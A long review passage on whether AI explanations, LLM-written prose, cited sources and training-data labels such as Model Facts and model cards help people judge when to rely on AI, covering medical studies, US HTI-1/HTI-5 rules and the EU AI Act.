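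Two further studies, which Ud Din and colleagues discuss but did not include among the 51, help explain the failures. In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Heat maps did not reduce overreliance, and because people had designed them by hand, a faulty heat-map algorithm can't be to blame. In 2024, Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, so a warning sign in a heat map may go unnoticed.

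The two studies that found protection, both by Cabitza and colleagues, used something other than ordinary heat maps. One showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think these designs work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted area.

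In an experiment on chest X-rays, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave physicians AI advice that was sometimes wrong (*Care to Explain?*, 2024). The AI explained its advice either with similar past images or with a box around the suspicious area, as described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that radiologists were more accurate with the boxes than with the past images. But the physicians also trusted the AI more when it drew a box, whether or not its advice was correct.

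## Explanations written by language models

Heat maps and feature attributions take some skill to read, so developers have begun using language models to turn them into ordinary sentences. These sentences score well for clarity and plausibility. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help a reader judge a forecast, including forecasts made from inputs unlike the training data.

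The forecasting model predicted how much electricity a house near Paris would use in the coming week. Its inputs were the house's consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. It was trained on 140 weeks of data, in which the house averaged about 178 kWh a week, and its forecasts for the next 60 weeks were off by about 21 kWh on average. For each forecast, the researchers gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the inputs, the Shapley values and the forecasting model's average error. The language models had up to 200 words to explain to a lay reader why the model made that forecast and how much to trust it.

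The experiment again used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, to judge these explanations, with instructions to judge as someone who knows only a little statistics. Newer models have since superseded both. The experiment can suggest a hypothesis about how people would react to such text, but it is not evidence for that hypothesis.

### Forecasts that contradict the season

The house used more electricity in winter, mainly for heating. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers replaced the previous seven weeks' consumption with figures that made no sense for the time of year. In the colder months, they set the most recent week to about 51 kWh, a fifth below the lowest figure in the data. In the warmer months, they set it to about 328 kWh, a fifth above the highest. They gave earlier weeks somewhat smaller figures, so all seven winter figures fell below the real range, but only the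 four most recent summer figures were above it.

The researchers then ran the forecasting model on the altered inputs, recalculated the Shapley values and had the language models write new explanations. The forecast followed from the inputs, the Shapley values added up to the forecast, and the explanations described those values, so checking them against each other would reveal nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a reader had to notice that a French house was unlikely to use so little electricity in January.

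The attributions were poorly suited to showing this. The forecasting model consisted of decision trees, which sort cases only by whether each input is above or below certain cut-offs. Weeks of 51 kWh and 64 kWh, roughly the lowest in the data, most likely fall on the same side of every cut-off. If so, they produce the same forecast and attributions.

Readers had to call each forecast reliable or unreliable, depending on whether its inputs looked normal. They always saw the inputs, the attributions and the model's average error, with or without the prose. The percentages of correct judgments were:

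| Reader | Unaltered, no prose | Unaltered, prose | Altered, no prose | Altered, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95.0% | 98.3% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 55.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

With the written explanations, readers flagged half as many altered cases. If calling a forecast reliable counts as following it, the detection gap fell from 25 points to 13. Nearly all of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, because GPT-4o accepted almost every forecast even without the explanations.

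Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the prose made the strange inputs seem reasonable, but a general rise in trust would explain the figures equally well. In their statistical model, the prose multiplied the odds that readers would answer "reliable" by about 3.1 for altered cases and 3.3 for unaltered ones. The percentage rose less for unaltered cases because readers already accepted nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because readers wrongly rejected only ten unaltered forecasts, but it does not suggest that the prose was especially persuasive about the altered ones.

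A general rise in trust also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, this almost makes up for the missed warnings, and a user with these detection rates would get 83.6 right without the prose and 83.4 with it. The prose would do real harm where a mistake on an unfamiliar case is much worse than a false alarm.

### Prose about a different week

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information about the case at hand. For their placebos, Lukassen and colleagues showed readers text that a language model had written about a different week. They left the forecasts unaltered and asked readers to guess how large the forecast's error was by choosing one of four ranges.

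| What readers saw | Correct guesses | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No prose | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Prose about this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Prose about another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of prose significantly improved accuracy. Confidence rose by about the same amount with both, so Lukassen and colleagues attribute the increase to the presence of text rather than its content.

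The evidence for this is weak. Both average increases were around a tenth of a point, and the one for the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance. The two readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the real prose but only to 3.71 with the placebo. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the real prose and rose to 4.09 with the placebo.

The placebos could also reassure users, because text about another week would often include the same average error and similar reassurance based on it. In one of the researchers' examples, the text ends with "You can reasonably trust the prediction", although that forecast was 16% too low. The test therefore shows at most that the details about the particular week were unimportant. Text without any reassurance might not have raised confidence.

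Experiments testing placebo explanations on people have had mixed results. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) describe one experiment in which placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In their own earlier study, people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebos. So an explanation's content can matter to people, at least when they are trying to learn something.

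### Written explanations and human readers

The closest experiment with people supports part of the hypothesis. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a table of facts whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case. One group saw only the predictions, and the other groups also saw GPT-4o's explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

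Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and in an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The three explanation styles were similar in length, but reliance seemed to fall back when the style was extremely persuasive, so people were probably responding to more than the amount of text.

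Other experiments have found more benefit from written explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people law-school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. With the AI's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right one. With answers alone, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in overall accuracy was large (72.5% with explanations, 48.5% without).

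The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. People given a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but find it harder to compare a description of a pattern with the picture.

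Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose science problems that most of their participants couldn't solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants had to say whether each was correct. They accepted these percentages of the answers:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
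| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that all the explanations except the two-sided one persuade people without informing them. Judging by their figures, though, every kind of explanation seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones was 6 points with the answer alone, 16 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either the full reasoning text or the two-sided argument. Each group had 25 people, so some of the improvement may be chance. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided argument, which gives it the clearest advantage for catching errors.

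None of these experiments compared familiar with unfamiliar cases, so they show only how written explanations affect people when an AI is right or wrong.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots often provide links to web pages along with an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions all affected how much they relied on ChatGPT.

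The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of people had got these questions right. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats. They agreed with Theta this often:

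| Format | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones, which shows how misleading the questions were. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7 points, undoing much of the reduction from sources alone.

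Sources alone gave the highest accuracy overall, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and people agreed with it at the same rates, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. A general increase in reliance improves accuracy when the AI is usually right, as with the heat maps that Senoner and colleagues gave radiologists.

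Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they hadn't. People who choose to click may be more careful, so the links may account for only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues note that their sources were real and mostly accurate, and that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

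Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil but put its population at 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

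People may rely on an explanation most when it appears to make their own checking unnecessary. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. About 70% of the facts were correct. The group that could read the whole article accepted 71.5% of the facts, the group shown three relevant paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and the group shown a language model's explanation accepted 86.5%.

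These rates and the groups' overall accuracy imply that people accepted roughly 26% of the false claims with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The researchers had told the last group that a different AI would check each claim and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the language model to justify every claim, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected.

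### Cited sources and training data

A source attached to an answer is evidence about that answer. Unlike provenance disclosure, it doesn't show what data the model trained on or which kinds of question it handles badly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the answers and explanations without using the sources, and the researchers then added links that another system, Perplexity, had found for the same questions. The links could still help, because people could open them and check the facts.

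A user might instead learn from provenance disclosure that a chatbot's training data end in a certain year or contain little text in her language. This would give her a reason to check certain answers, but she would still need a source to check them against.

Sources can help only where somebody has already recorded the answer. No web page contains next week's electricity consumption or the diagnosis for a new X-ray, so someone using a model for these tasks has to judge whether it is likely to be reliable on that case. Lukassen and colleagues gave all their readers a little provenance by telling them the house's location and the dates of the measurements, but not the lowest and highest weekly consumption in the training data. Those two figures would have made the altered ones easy to spot.

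Palod and colleagues note that people often treat a model's reasoning text as a "provenance explanation", meaning an account of how the model reached a particular answer. This term adds to the confusion, because such an account is a kind of output explanation and has nothing to do with where the training data came from.

### How prose can make an unusual case look ordinary

Turning numbers into sentences can remove the only sign that something is wrong. The example from Lukassen and colleagues mentions "decreases in recent usage" but gives none of the seven weekly consumption figures. The same phrase would fit a week of 150 kWh or 51 kWh. Readers in the experiment could still see the figures in a list, but a busy person might read only the prose.

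The reassurance is also misplaced because it is based on the forecasting model's average error in ordinary weeks. Applying that average to an altered week gives the reader a specific but wrong reason to be less cautious.

Fluent prose also tends to be consistent. The contradictions in Theta's explanations gave people a chance to notice a mistake, but an accurate description of the attributions for an altered forecast may contain no contradictions. Lukassen and colleagues point out that language models can draw on a good deal of information about heating and the seasons, and might have been expected to flag the strange inputs. However, the prompt asked for an interpretation of the forecast and did not mention checking the inputs. A different prompt or a newer model might do better. Lukassen and colleagues also propose showing a separate signal of unusual inputs before the prose.

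Even if all of this is true of the text, it may not explain why readers flagged fewer altered cases, since any added text might have had the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues ran their placebo test only on unaltered forecasts, so they can't separate the two possibilities. An experiment could do so by showing people familiar and unfamiliar cases with no text, the real explanation, an explanation of another case, or equally long text that offers no reassurance, such as a description of the house. If added text has a general effect, all three texts should raise the odds of acceptance by similar amounts for both kinds of case. If the real explanation makes unfamiliar cases look ordinary, it should raise the odds of accepting those cases more than the other texts do, and more than it does for familiar cases.

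A placebo explanation written for an ordinary January week might alert readers if it appeared beside consumption figures of 51 kWh, because the two wouldn't match. The researchers could avoid this by swapping explanations between altered weeks from the same season. They could also remove the reassuring advice about confidence from the end of some real explanations, to find out whether the account of the forecast misleads people even without it.

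## Labels that tell clinicians where a model was trained and tested

In medicine, provenance disclosure is often a label modelled on food and drug labels. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians who use a model's output. Their example describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, Model Facts was the first product label for AI in health care.

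The idea came when someone asked whether another of the team's models could help decide who should go to intensive care. The team had built that model to predict, at admission, which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss palliative care with them early. It had performed well on old records, at other hospitals and in live use.

In 2015, Microsoft researchers described a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals in the training data had sent them to intensive care, where treatment had worked. A hospital that used those predictions to decide who needed less treatment would have endangered these patients.

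A patient with asthma could be well within that model's training range, so comparing her with the training population would not reveal the danger. The model's predictions assume that patients will get the same care as the training patients, so they no longer hold if doctors use them to withhold that care. A label can help by stating what the model is for, because doctors sometimes use models for the wrong purpose. INFLUENCE, for example, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment, but people have used it to choose the initial treatment.

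### Reading the label at another hospital

Suppose a doctor at another hospital has the sepsis label in front of her and wants to know whether the model suits her patient. The label has seven main parts:

| Part of the label | What it covers | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | The model and the place the label was written for | Whether the label applies to her hospital at all |
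| Summary | The model's task | Whether it answers her question |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the risk score | Whether her hospital records the same information |
| Validation and performance | Test results and the population they apply to | Whether anyone has tested the model on patients like hers |
| Uses and directions | The intended use and target population | Whether her patient belongs to the target population |
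| Warnings | Situations in which not to use the model | Whether one of them applies to her patient |
| Other information | Links to publications | Where to find what the page leaves out |

She should stop when she reads the locale, because one of the warnings is to use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it. Sendak and colleagues want every hospital that adopts a model to produce a new label with local results. They compare this to the records hospitals keep of which antibiotics work against local bacteria. To write the new label, her hospital would first have to test the model on its own patients, and that test would probably protect them more than the label itself.

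The locale, like the list of training sites in the Indiana example, can't help a doctor decide which of her patients the model is likely to get wrong. The warnings are more useful for this. The sepsis label warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A doctor normally knows whether her patient has already had sepsis or is in intensive care without looking anything up.

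In the earlier example of a hundred cases, a user who always followed the model got 83 right. If the warnings covered a quarter of the unfamiliar cases and none of the familiar ones, and she always obeyed them, she would get 84 right. To do better, she would have to recognise unfamiliar cases that the developers had not thought to list.

Sendak and colleagues argue that AUC gives no practical guidance to a doctor who has just received an alert, partly because it ignores how common the disease is. The doctor needs to know what share of alerts are correct at her own hospital.

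### What clinicians ask for

The Model Facts label is one of several formats. Google researchers introduced a better-known one, the model card, which covers a model's training data, intended uses and performance in one or two pages. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in the Netherlands about what such documents should contain. Eight were clinicians, in fields such as oncology and cardiology, and eight developed or introduced medical AI.

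Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. At the end, participants commented on three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when publishing prediction models. The interviewers then sorted the comments into themes. They found participants through professional contacts and LinkedIn, and 18 of the 26 clinicians they invited declined, so those who took part were probably more interested in AI than most.

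Most participants wanted clinicians to be able to compare their own patients with the training population. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer, which has spread to a few nearby lymph nodes, would also work for a patient with N2 cancer, which has spread further. Another wanted to know which patients the developers had left out, such as pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30.

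The clinician who asked about N1 and N2 was looking at an entry on "class imbalance" in the TRIPOD-AI example. In machine learning, this term usually refers to how often each outcome occurs, but the clinician may have thought it described which kinds of patient the data include. Other clinicians also thought the entry was important but found its wording too technical.

Clinicians also wanted to know how many patients the training data included, because they saw a large number as a sign of a good model. That number can be misleading, because a large dataset can still contain very few patients like the one being treated. Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of the same size, but the resulting networks did not do equally well in Indiana.

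Participants disagreed about what should happen when a patient falls outside the stated range. Some of the AI experts wanted the software to block such predictions or show a pop-up warning. Several clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, and some expected colleagues to ignore pop-ups. One argued that age limits are crude, since some 72-year-olds are much fitter than some people in their sixties.

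This objection is reasonable against an age limit on a treatment, but weaker against an age limit on a model. The doctor may be right that her 72-year-old patient resembles a healthy 65-year-old. But a model that uses age will still receive the number 72, and if no training patient was over 70, nobody knows how well it handles that number.

Of the three formats, participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label most and the model card least, although everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their opinions. They still wanted more information on the label, including the number of training patients and the criteria for including them. Several clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read much about a model, and that people would probably skip or forget disclaimers. Adding everything participants asked for would make the label harder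 to use in the time clinicians have.

### Do labels improve decisions?

Mingels and colleagues did not test whether the information helps clinicians make better decisions. People's preferences are a poor guide to what improves their decisions, as Liu and colleagues found with interactive explanations.

No published experiment appears to have compared how well clinicians catch a model's errors with and without a Model Facts label or a model card. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Six years later, Mingels and colleagues noted that nobody had tested the label thoroughly. They also found little research on how to help users recognise and act on known gaps in a model's data. Researchers have tested descriptions of training data on lay users, whose task differs from that of clinicians.

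The closest evidence from health care is about whether people understand the label. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label, including its table of validation and performance results. Doctors who don't understand the table can't use it to judge a patient, even if they remember it.

There is better evidence for the "drug facts box" that helped inspire the label. In a randomised trial published by Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch in 2009, American adults said which of two heartburn drugs they would take. Among those who saw drug facts boxes, 68% chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print from drug advertisements.

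The trial's participants chose between two products with both labels in front of them. A hospital committee deciding which sepsis model to buy is in a similar position. A doctor who meets an unusual patient months after reading a label is in a different one, so the trial is only weak evidence that the label would help her. A closer test would give clinicians the label days before a series of cases, some outside the model's training range, and count how often they still followed the model inside and outside that range.

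### The US rule on health records

Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required something similar to a Model Facts label. It applies to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. If the software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, its developer must give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists their main subjects, including who built and funded the tool, its intended population, its known limits, its training data and its validation results.

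The rule covers many hospitals but not all of their AI. In a 2021 survey cited by ASTP/ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals had certified record software. However, the Duke institute describes the duty as applying to AI products that record vendors distribute, so tools a hospital builds itself or buys elsewhere may not come with the attributes.

Even where the rule applies, the person who sees the alert may never see this information. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers can display the attributes directly, put them behind further clicks or link to them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advises clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" This advice suggests that not all clinicians see them automatically.

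As of early December 2026, the requirement still applies, but it will end in a few weeks. In October, ONC released a rule called HTI-5 that removes the source attributes for predictive tools, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on it. After that, developers may continue to publish the information voluntarily.

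The office originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still ends the labels, even though most public comments on that part opposed it. The expected saving of about $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the labels cost.

One reason the office gave was that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. A February letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) quotes the office's claim that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened, recorded or changed an attribute. According to Healthcare Dive, the proposed rule also stated that there was no public evidence of benefits to patients, such as hospitals withdrawing poor algorithms or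 testing them on local data.

The lack of public evidence is a weak argument against the requirement, because it was less than a year old when the office proposed to end it and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened a web page. But supporters of the labels haven't produced evidence that they improve decisions. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Like the Dutch interviews, the survey shows demand for the information.

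Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside, but argues that the labels are mainly meant for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. A committee has time to compare the training population with the hospital's own patients, and can refuse to buy a model or keep it out of intensive care. This would protect patients without requiring any doctor to remember the label. But it works only for differences that affect a whole hospital, ward or easily defined group of patients. An unusual patient on a ward where the model normally works well would still depend on the doctor, or on software that checks each case.

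Hospitals don't always get enough information for this. California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022, and many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances and had little insight into how the models worked. The letter describing these replies doesn't give the number of hospitals and was written to oppose the change. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to get them from the developer. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them in the purchase contract and again with every update, which will probably be easier for large hospitals than small ones.

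Labels need updates because a hospital could still have a description of the 2024 version of a model long after the developer had retrained the model on data from different patients. HTI-1 required developers to review the attributes and their risk management regularly. HTI-5 removes that duty as well, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

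### Medical devices and the European Union

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools in health records are not subject to FDA review, so only the discrimination rule covers them. That rule might help a group of patients whom a model treats unfairly, but it does not require anyone to tell a doctor that her patient is unlike those in the training data.

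In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on labelling for AI that counts as a medical device. It recommends that manufacturers describe the data they used to develop and test the model, report performance for different groups of patients and explain known limitations. The draft includes an example of a model card. FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can meet the law in another way.

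Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe any features of the system that help explain its output. Where appropriate, they must cover performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training, validation and test data.

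The provider must give this information to the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For a hospital model, this is usually the hospital. The Act requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign human oversight to suitably trained people, but it does not require a hospital to display the training range beside each result.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed set them to begin in August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as these, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028.

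### What companies disclose

Audits of medical AI products suggest that much of the information clinicians ask for is not public. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 did not report a test at more than one site, 59 did not give the number of patients or images in the test, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic groups.

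Some of these companies may have run larger tests without reporting them, and hospitals may get more detail from a manual or a sales team. But a doctor or researcher who has only the public summary can't tell whether a larger test went unreported or never took place.

Public information in Europe has similar gaps. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified for sale there. The products received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data was among the items most often missing. Fourteen products are too few to represent the whole market.

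In the largest of these audits, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined documents for 692 devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not report their ages, so for most devices a doctor could not have used the documents to check whether the device had been tested on people of her patient's age.

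## Descriptions of training data shown to users

Most experiments on descriptions of training data have used lay readers and less technical texts than the labels for clinicians. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) started from the datasheet, a form on which a dataset's creators record how they built it and what it is for. Datasheets are for engineers, so Anik and Bunt rewrote them for people who only use the finished system.

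Their version had five headings: how the developers collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential problems, and general information. Under each heading, users could open a list of questions with short answers. For a collection of face pictures, one answer gave its size (13,233 pictures of 5,749 people), and another described how a person had labelled each expression from the face and the context of the photograph.

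Anik and Bunt first interviewed 17 people about an early version. All liked the idea, and 16 thought such a description could affect their trust in a system. Nine didn't know that machine learning could be unfair, and one said that a computer program should be fair because computers are so accurate. Participants saw little use in knowing who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, so Anik and Bunt dropped those questions. One of the two machine-learning experts in the group doubted that users should see the list of problems, saying that people would complain about any dataset that came with one.

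### Ratings of balanced and flawed data

In the main study, another 27 people read descriptions of the data behind four imaginary systems. Two of the systems advised on bail and recognised facial expressions. Their descriptions contained what Anik and Bunt call red flags, such as a lopsided mix of races and sexes, a small sample and a record of earlier problems. The other two assessed university applications and identified speakers by voice, and their data looked fairly balanced. The median ratings were:

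| Rating | Scale | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Description gave an idea of the data | 1–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, so people probably took in what they read and rated systems lower for poor data. But the bail system always had flawed data and the admissions system always had balanced data, so part of the difference may come from what people think of computers that advise on bail. Even with the flawed data, median trust was slightly above the middle of its scale. Nobody rated the systems without seeing a description, so the study can't show whether good descriptions raised trust, bad ones lowered it, or both.

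In interviews afterwards, five of the 27 said the mere existence of a description made them trust a system more, because it showed the organisation was trying to be open. The other 22 said it depended on the contents. One of them gave a system credit for disclosing a 3.7% margin of error but called the figure "unacceptable".

All the ratings were opinions about whole systems. Participants never saw a prediction, so the study didn't test how they would respond to an out-of-distribution case. However, two people with machine-learning experience compared a particular case with the training data, as a user with an unfamiliar case needs to do. One imagined being an applicant from India whom the admissions system had turned down, and said that they would check the demographics and doubt the decision if only 1% of the data came from Indians. The same person noticed that most applicants in the admissions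 data came from Canada, although this was one of the "balanced" datasets, so data that looks balanced to most readers can still include almost nobody like a particular applicant.

Participants also had far more time than most users would. They spent an average of 31 minutes on the four descriptions and questionnaires during a video call with a researcher who had asked them to explore the material.

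### More detail, more trust

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) examined how much a description of training data should contain. Its 32 participants assessed AI systems using either a summary of the training data or a detailed description with the same core content. The detailed version produced higher ratings for trust, fairness and understanding. It also took more mental effort, but participants still preferred it. Letting people open the details on demand did not reliably reduce the effort, though they felt they learned more that way.

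It is unclear whether participants understood more. Anik and Bunt asked them to name each system's advantages and disadvantages and tried to score the answers for accuracy, but people drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) warn that the detailed description would look like a clear success on the usual measures even if it only made people overconfident. Some participants read the parts that interested them and skipped others. The summaries sometimes left people unsure about a system, which Anik and Bunt treat as a risk of giving too little information. Some of that doubt may have been well calibrated, since people who know little about a system have reason to be unsure of it.

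An earlier experiment, by Anik and Bunt in 2024, came closer to testing what people can do with a description. Thirty-nine people read about an automated hiring system's training data, either as a story or as questions and answers, and then criticised the system. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were. Accuracy measures performance rather than opinion, but a person who can name a weakness in a hiring system may still fail to recognise an applicant whom it affects. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 experiment asked participants to accept or reject predictions on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

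### Accurate labels and visible errors

Participants in these studies had only the description to rely on. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether people keep a good impression of the data after seeing evidence that the system is faulty. They showed 430 people a website called Emotion Reader AI, which supposedly recognised facial expressions after training on nearly 10,000 pictures that volunteers had labelled. The researchers had invented the system and used no AI.

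About half of the participants saw a sample of training pictures in which every happy face had the label "happy" and every sad face the label "sad". The rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong. After rating how credible the data were, some participants went straight to the questions about trust. Others first saw the system classify two white faces and two Black faces. It got either all four right or only the white faces right.

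The labels made a very large difference to how credible people found the data, about three points on a seven-point scale. It didn't matter whether a crowd worker or the participants themselves seemed to have done the labelling. Chen and Sundar then estimated "cognitive trust", meaning trust in the system's competence, for people who had found the data more or less credible:

| Credibility of the data | No examples shown | Black faces misclassified | All faces classified correctly |
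|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 3.53 | 4.61 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| High | 5.62 | 3.66 | 5.75 |

A credible dataset did not keep this kind of trust high once people saw the errors. Among those who saw the Black faces misclassified, trust was about 3.6 regardless of how credible they found the data. The score was based on how strongly people disagreed with five negative statements about the system, so it may measure suspicion more than confidence. Two obvious errors out of four would make most people suspicious.

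The results were different for affective trust, a feeling of emotional connection with the system, and behavioural trust, a willingness to act on its advice. People who had found the data credible gave higher ratings on both, even after seeing the biased results. Chen and Sundar therefore warn that showing people well-labelled data could lead them to rely on a system they have just watched fail. They suggest that participants may have dismissed two errors as a one-off, or given more weight to the training data than to four examples.

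Penn State's news release, *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, reports that people's emotional connection with the system and desire to use it did not go down after they saw the bias, but the paper's analysis supports a narrower claim. It compares people who had different opinions of the data, and both groups could have lost trust. Ratings were also low across the whole experiment, averaging 2.6 out of 7 for affective trust and 3.1 for behavioural trust. Chen and Sundar randomly assigned the labels but not people's opinions of them, so some of the link between credibility and trust may reflect that some people are more trusting than others.

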